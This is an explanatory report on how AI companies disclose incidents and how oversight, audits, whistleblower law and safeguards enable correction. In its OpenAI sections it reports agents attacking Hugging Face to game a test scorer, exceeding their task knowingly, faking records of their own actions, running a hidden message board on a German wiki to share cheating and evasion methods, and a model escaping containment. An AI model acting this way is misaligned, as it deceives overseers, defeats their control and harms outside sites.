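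## How do AI companies limit what staff and outsiders can reveal?

Outsiders who want to correct an AI system need records that usually only the company has. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, for example, anyone can see the injuries, but the company holds the sensor data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent's tool use and written reasoning can help identify why it did something harmful, and recommends what developers should keep for investigators.

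A company can restrict information by making accurate disclosures that omit the fact that matters, by letting investigators in but setting the scope of their work, or by having staff sign confidentiality agreements. It can also rely on legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. If lawyers run an internal inquiry, the company can often keep their findings out of court. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, but an outsider has to know enough to ask about them.

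### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

All of these restrictions have legitimate uses. Details of a security flaw help attackers until somebody fixes it, and a chatbot's logs contain private conversations. An employee accused of a mistake deserves a hearing before the company names them. Managers may avoid asking their lawyers whether a product is legal if they expect the lawyers' notes to end up in court.

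A company can cite a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as security, to protect itself, so it helps to check whether the restriction fits the reason. Security can justify withholding how an attack worked, but rarely when managers learned of it. A restriction based on security should also end once the flaw is fixed. If a company can't safely tell the public something, it can often still tell a regulator or the person harmed. It also matters whom the omissions favour, as it did in the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals.

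California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could therefore later compare the justification with what the company removed.

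### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too. Cruise later said that the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise met several regulators the next day. By then roughly 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a review Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff planned to rely on the full video to show regulators the dragging. Nobody mentioned it aloud, and a poor internet connection disrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging began.

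California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Self Drive News' *Cruise Incident Report Analysis* attributes the suspension to the missing details. Between 3 and 24 October, other Cruise cars were on the road with the same software. In November, the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision. If Cruise had given a full account on 3 October, that repair might have come weeks earlier.

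Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They found that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intended to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a misunderstanding of what regulators required (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

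Cruise paid for the review (Fortune, 2024), but it severely criticized the company. Cruise released the report on 25 January, but publication was not entirely voluntary. The company told California's utilities regulator, which also oversees driverless taxis, that one of the regulator's judges had ordered it to attach the report to a settlement motion due on 30 January (Cruise, 2024).

The later penalties make the finding on motive harder to accept. Cruise paid $112,500 to the utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. A company may sign such an admission partly to end a case, but the admission is still better evidence than a favourable finding in a review the company paid for. The finding and the admission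 could both be true if most of the staff were careless but the written report involved more than carelessness.

The omissions also favoured Cruise. It was eager to correct reports that its taxi had caused the accident, so it made sure people knew about the human driver, but not about the dragging.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders much more access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research and was contracting with METR. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

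OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

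OpenAI itself added one of the seven questions, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of the test's tasks were impossible and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, but this was also the question most likely to shift some of the responsibility away from OpenAI.

Within these limits, the investigators still established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about the program that scored the test, so that they could trick it. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of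 their own actions, though the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough material. It first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in draft reports that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196. They then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. This kind of check can show that transcripts were left out only if investigators already know about the message board the agents used.

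OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It cut some context about how the main model was trained and used, details of how often the agents' environments reset, and some figures, citing intellectual property. It also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, whereas the investigators' private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Those conclusions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether it will recur.

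The material was too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. In one case the model summarised an agent's deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

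They also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, sees this as a structural problem. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion".

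In the same article, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compares the review to a plane crash inquiry with the wreckage already destroyed. The comparison overstates the loss of records, since OpenAI handed over more than 1,000 transcripts that it said were unredacted. It fits the model better, because the investigators couldn't question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI had a good safety reason for this, and it said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

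### The message board on a German wiki

Nine days after METR published its report, Reuters revealed another incident. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

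Willison's timeline of the incident begins with test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A moderator cleaned up DseWiki on 2 June, but two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, then briefly resumed in early July.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Lawyers have a reason to be wary of new inquiries, since written findings may later become evidence in a lawsuit, but that doesn't show which account is right.

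OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the Reuters story. It said the episode was misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Both points have some merit. OpenAI had said publicly in August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and METR's report mentions this in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

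But the earlier disclosures didn't notify the people whose sites the agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, had still not heard from OpenAI as of 9 September. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. A private message to Leitner would have revealed no security flaw or trade secret. OpenAI may have neglected to contact him rather than decided not to, or it may have contacted DseWiki's operator, whom Reuters couldn't reach.

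It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. Nolan reports that the researchers say visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki before the agents abruptly stopped. The agents could have stopped because their tasks had ended. But if staff shut them down on 22 June, somebody at the company knew about an unauthorised message board five days before the on-call team let a suspicious test continue.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. A report sent before the Reuters story would suggest that OpenAI was willing to inform a regulator while avoiding publicity, whereas a later one would suggest that it acted because journalists had found out.

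### Exit agreements that barred criticism

Former employees can describe what a company leaves out, if they are free to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described how Microsoft had bypassed OpenAI's safety board, refused to sign and was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million.

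Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such a power, though he may have signed them without noticing it. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticizing the company and promised not to cancel their equity.

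An ordinary confidentiality agreement would have protected OpenAI's trade secrets. A ban on criticism also covers opinions and facts that are already public, so the need to keep technology secret can't justify it. Companies often include such bans in settlements that give the departing employee something new in return, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned.

Such agreements also make a former employee's silence nearly useless as evidence that a company has no serious safety problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has such a problem. Without an agreement, a former employee has an 80% chance of speaking out if there is a problem and a 10% chance if there isn't. If the employee stays silent, the probability of a problem falls to 18%. If an agreement cuts the chances of speaking out to 10% and 1%, silence lowers the probability of a problem only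 to 48%.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and ask the company's permission before talking to regulators. Such a permission requirement would be more serious than a ban on public criticism, because regulators can receive trade secrets in confidence. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI now promises to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith, but an internal policy protects them only as far as the company is willing to apply it to itself.

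### Whom California's whistleblower law protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the largest AI models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report serious dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate, but not if they go to a journalist.

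The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

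These conditions would exclude many useful warnings. An OpenAI employee who knew about the German wiki would have had trouble arguing that it put 50 lives at risk, and an engineer whose job had nothing to do with safety wouldn't be covered. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous practice may be legal. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) concludes that such changes weakened safeguards critics had sought. A narrow definition spares companies and officials from sorting through ordinary workplace disputes, but limiting what can be reported would have done this without limiting who can report it.

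The law's requirements for internal reporting are more promising. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee monthly and send summaries to its officers and directors quarterly. This makes it harder for a warning to stop at a middle manager. But a quarterly summary would have been too slow for the Hugging Face breach, which came about six weeks after a team first noticed the message board.

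No one is publicly known to have used the new protections. This is weak evidence that no one has, because employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General must begin publishing anonymous, combined figures in 2027.

The closest public case began too early for the law to cover it. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI didn't immediately respond to the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

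### Whether companies are punished for candour

A company that publishes its failures gives critics and lawyers material to use against it. It also has more to hand over in an inquiry or lawsuit than a rival that keeps no records of its agents' misbehaviour. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, an engineer's commentary, calls the two incident reports that OpenAI published in July 2026 "unusually candid". Federal and state inquiries followed, and in November four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach and a list of similar incidents.

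A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let D be what an incident costs a company that discloses it, X the extra cost if someone else exposes it first, and q the chance of exposure. Disclosure is cheaper when

q > D ÷ (D + X)

If disclosure costs a company $10 million, and exposure after concealment would cost that plus another $40 million, the company should disclose once the chance of exposure passes 20%. If lawsuits raise the cost of disclosure to $40 million and the extra cost of exposure stays the same, the threshold rises to 50%. Punishing disclosure therefore encourages silence unless the penalty for concealment rises too. Whistleblower protections make exposure more likely, while bans on criticism make it less likely.

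The Cruise case shows how much concealment can worsen the consequences of an accident. A human driver had started the accident, and if Cruise had promptly explained that its robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian, it might have faced only a recall and a shorter suspension. Instead, Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive resigned, and it faced a criminal case. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, though it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

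The 2026 cases also support the argument less than they seem to. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI did, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret. The advocacy groups took several of their other examples from news reports, and they sued five companies whose records of disclosure differ. OpenAI also kept publishing after the bad press, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, though, and nobody outside the company can count the incidents it left out.

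The argument is strongest for incidents that leave no trace outside the company, since exposure is then unlikely and depends almost entirely on staff. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident and that lawmakers should expand them. A legal duty would make candour less of a disadvantage because less open rivals would have to disclose their incidents too. That may be one reason OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

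## Which arrangements make correction more likely?

A law that makes AI companies disclose incidents would help people detect faults, but a company can report a fault in full and still not fix it. Most remedies for weak oversight similarly repair only one or two steps of the correction pathway. The best evidence that a remedy works is a system that improved because of it.

### The face-analysis companies that improved after an audit

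One well-measured improvement followed an audit that didn't need any company's permission. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They sent the results to the makers, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, that December, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the comparison in 2019.

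| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, still had high error rates on darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

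This comparison doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, and IBM released its version 66 days after receiving the results. The conditions also favoured correction, because outsiders could test the products as ordinary customers, the companies were competitors, and better training data seems to have fixed much of the problem.

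The repeat test also checked IBM's repair. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found, but it had counted only the faces on which its program was at least 99% confident.

These results are old and cover a narrow task. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Amazon had not submitted its software. Most of the algorithms performed a different task, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Fixing the fault that an audit measures can therefore leave related faults in place.

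A repair can also harm other people. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### New York's law and the missing audits

A law can require audits of every product, so that auditing doesn't depend on researchers choosing the right target, as public audits do. In July 2023 New York City became the first place to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race, and they must post a summary online and notify candidates.

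The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity their audit reveals. The law was designed mainly to help people detect bias, and it relies on applicants, competitors and other laws to make employers act.

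For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The definition of a covered tool probably explains part of the shortfall. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies exclusively on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the main part in the decision. An employer could therefore stay exempt through formal oversight alone, if a manager nominally gives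 the interview more weight but nearly always follows the software's ranking. The law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the employer's account.

The employer also has little to gain from deciding that the law applies. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented price), skipping it saves money unless the chance of that fine exceeds about 3.7%. Publishing a bad result may also help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which could cost far more than the fine. Enforcement has relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

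A missing audit isn't evidence that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use the kind of software the law covers, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may have hidden a bad result. Researchers can therefore count the employers who comply but not those who don't, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

The published audits look reassuring, perhaps because employers with bad results could avoid publishing theirs. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the impact ratios in an early set of 13 reports were above 0.8. Its own collection of 116 audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Most of these audits also showed no apparent breach of the 0.8 rule, but many lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, which could have concealed a breach. Suppose that in the example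 above another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 50 in 140, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.71.

The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, so a complaint could fail at the escalating step before any official looked at it.

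The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. More inspectors will help with bad audits, but they will struggle with missing audits unless they can find out which employers use the software and how.

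A better law could require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. An inspector could then prove a violation by showing that a declaration was false. The city could also keep all the audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them, and found that some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. These changes would add paperwork for employers whose tools do no harm, and they would only reveal bias. Correcting it also requires a duty to investigate poor results and to retest the tool after changing it.

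### What Article 14 gives the overseer

New York's law can exempt an employer because a person makes the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. According to the text on activeMind.legal, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is for risks that remain once a system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.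 Providers therefore can't use an overseer to justify selling a system that fails those requirements.

The article has two advantages over a rule that merely puts a person in charge. It covers several steps, from detecting an error to acting on it. It also makes the manufacturer responsible for a missing stop button or an unreadable warning, which makes it harder to blame everything on the person operating the system.

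But people who can catch errors don't always do so. The clerks in Polish job centres could override the profiling algorithm but seldom did. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and a manufacturer could meet its requirement on automation bias with a training video, even if the video didn't change how reviewers behave. Regulators could ask for results from tests that give reviewers cases with known errors. These tests would cost more than inspecting the controls, but they would show whether reviewers use the controls.

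For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 16% of them. If the same poor photograph misleads both reviewers, the figure could stay close to 40%. The EDPS notes that reviewers are less likely to influence each other if neither sees the other's answer, but that a reviewer who checks a colleague's decision has more chance to reflect on it. A second review of either kind takes staff time and also delays action on correct matches.

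Nobody knows how well Article 14 works, because its duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. Those are fair reasons, since companies can't easily meet unfinished standards, and New York's experience suggests that an unprepared regulator achieves little. But people judged by high-risk systems will have to rely on other laws for another 16 months or more.

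### The government order that withdrew two models

A government can also order a company to stop. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. By comparison, the investigation that led to Tesla's Autopilot recall took 28 months.

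The order shows that an outside authority can quickly stop a leading company's products, even when the company loses revenue and customers lose a tool they use. An outside authority can therefore act when a company won't decide to. But this order was a correction only if something had been wrong. The models' return after 19 days could mean that Anthropic had fixed a serious danger, or that the danger had never justified a withdrawal. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the department's evidence and its conditions for the models' return.

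Safeguards against abuse matter here because an official could use the same power to punish a critic or help a competitor. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that applies to other agencies. The threat of such an order can influence even companies that never receive one. An executive order that same month set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to leading models and said it created no licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in October an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme.

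The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, shows that strong powers can come with more openness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI and calls the FDA's accountability strong, though the ratings are one person's judgement. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a public database of harmful events, takes advice from expert committees and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. It had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025. Most of these devices do one narrow task that reviewers can evaluate, so the process may not work as well for a general-purpose model.

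Waiting for a court to order a model's withdrawal is slow, which matters if the model is already helping people attack hospitals. As a compromise, officials could order an immediate withdrawal that lapses after, say, 14 days unless a judge who has seen the evidence, including any secret parts, extends it. The government would then have to justify a long suspension, and a mistaken order would end without the company having to win a lawsuit.

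### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can build several safeguards without waiting for an audit or a government order, although some have little supporting evidence from AI systems.

| Arrangement | Step it repairs | Evidence from AI systems | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Detecting | Anthropic's test with 1,053 people | Airport X-ray screening |
| Automatic stopping | Deciding and acting | A failed shutdown at OpenAI | Railways |
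| Independent safety staff | Deciding | Individual cases, with mixed results | NASA |
| Confidential incident reports | Detecting and escalating | No measured effect on outcomes | Aviation |

Of the four arrangements, planting errors has the best evidence, at least as a way to measure oversight, because Anthropic used planted commands to show how few dangerous actions its testers stopped. It is less certain that planting errors also makes reviewers better. Immediate feedback, as in airport screening, may help, and the EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training relied on it more critically. An organization deploying AI could test whether feedback helps by giving it to half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups on a new set of errors.

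A small programme gives only a rough estimate of how many errors people catch. If clerks in the invented benefits office catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make people look harder. If one real case in 1,000 is wrong and the office plants one error per 100 cases, clerks will see about eleven errors for every one they would otherwise have seen. The measured rate may overstate how well clerks did before the programme, or will do after it ends.

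The office can also test what happens after a clerk detects an error. It could invent a claimant whose employer pays every four weeks, then check whether the clerk's report reaches someone who can change the software and whether that person responds. This would take staff time and could annoy people who feel tricked. The office would also have to keep the invented claimant out of the real payment system.

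### Stopping when nobody answers

Many trains sound an alarm if the driver stops responding to the controls, then brake if the driver still doesn't react. An AI system could similarly stop when a serious alert goes unanswered, rather than keep running because someone missed a message. OpenAI has planned such a mechanism as part of its revised escalation rules. The most relevant evidence so far is discouraging, since the automatic shutdown failed when an OpenAI model escaped its restricted environment in September 2026. This failure shows that the mechanism needs regular testing, but it is little evidence for or against automatic stopping itself, because the stop was not carried out.

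The main drawback is false stops. Suppose a company gets 200 serious alerts a month, two of them genuine, and staff answer 90% of both kinds in time. The other 20 alerts will stop the system automatically, and on average 19.8 of those stops will be false, or about 99 for each genuine problem caught this way. At $10,000 per false stop, the company would spend nearly $1 million to catch each genuine problem. That would be a reasonable price for preventing a break-in at another company, but too much for preventing a minor fault.

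If staff answered 99% of alerts, there would be only two automatic stops a month, but 99 of every 100 stops would still be false. Only more accurate alerts would reduce that proportion.

Railways can use this safeguard with little risk because a stationary train is usually safe. The equivalent for the benefits office is to let an unanswered flag expire and keep paying the claimant. If the office stopped the payment instead, the claimant could miss rent because a clerk was slow to respond.

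### Safety staff who don't answer to the product team

If a safety team reports to the head of a product, it has to tell its own boss when it thinks the launch should be delayed. Having the team report to someone else should make it easier to object, but the evidence for this comes mainly from other industries.

After the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a separate safety office that reported to the head of the agency. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. The investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. They recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The lesson for an AI company is to check who sets the safety team's budget, pay and promotions, not only whom it reports to.

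Staff with a separate budget still work for the same company. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with help from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Safety specialists may do better than these ordinary decision-makers, but the result is a reason to involve outsiders in the most important decisions.

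The AI cases in which a separate body had authority give mixed evidence. Independence does little unless the body can itself stop a system from being used. Michigan's hospital committee could switch off the sepsis alerts, but Microsoft could launch a model without waiting for the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

A veto also has drawbacks. Safety staff who take the blame for accidents but get no credit for useful products may veto too much, and a team that doesn't work on the product may misunderstand it. Product engineers may also stop looking for faults because they regard safety as someone else's job. One remedy is to let safety staff impose a short pause on their own but require them to give a senior body written reasons for extending it.

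### Reporting near misses as pilots do

Since 1976 American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This system gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, whereas whistleblower laws protect them from retaliation for reporting someone else's wrongdoing.

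A similar reporting system could be useful for AI because thousands of organisations use the same few models. A hospital that discovers a dangerous pattern of errors could warn others before they encounter it. The body receiving the reports would need to be independent of the developers and of the regulators who fine them, and companies' confidentiality agreements would have to let staff report to it.

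The aviation analogy is weaker at the detection step. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, but a clerk who approves a plausible false debt may never find out. Flying has also become much safer since 1976 for many other reasons, including better aircraft, so the safety record doesn't show how much the reports contributed. Waiving penalties can also feel unjust to the people harmed. The aviation scheme limits this by excluding crimes and accidents, and an AI scheme could likewise exclude cases where someone was seriously harmed.

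The number of reports would be a poor measure of how well a reporting scheme works. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) found that, from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may prevent more failures, or they may resolve them internally, where nobody else can learn from them. A new reporting scheme is likely to raise the number of known incidents at first, even if the systems are getting safer. A better test would be to follow a sample of reports and check how many led someone to change a system, and whether the same error came back.
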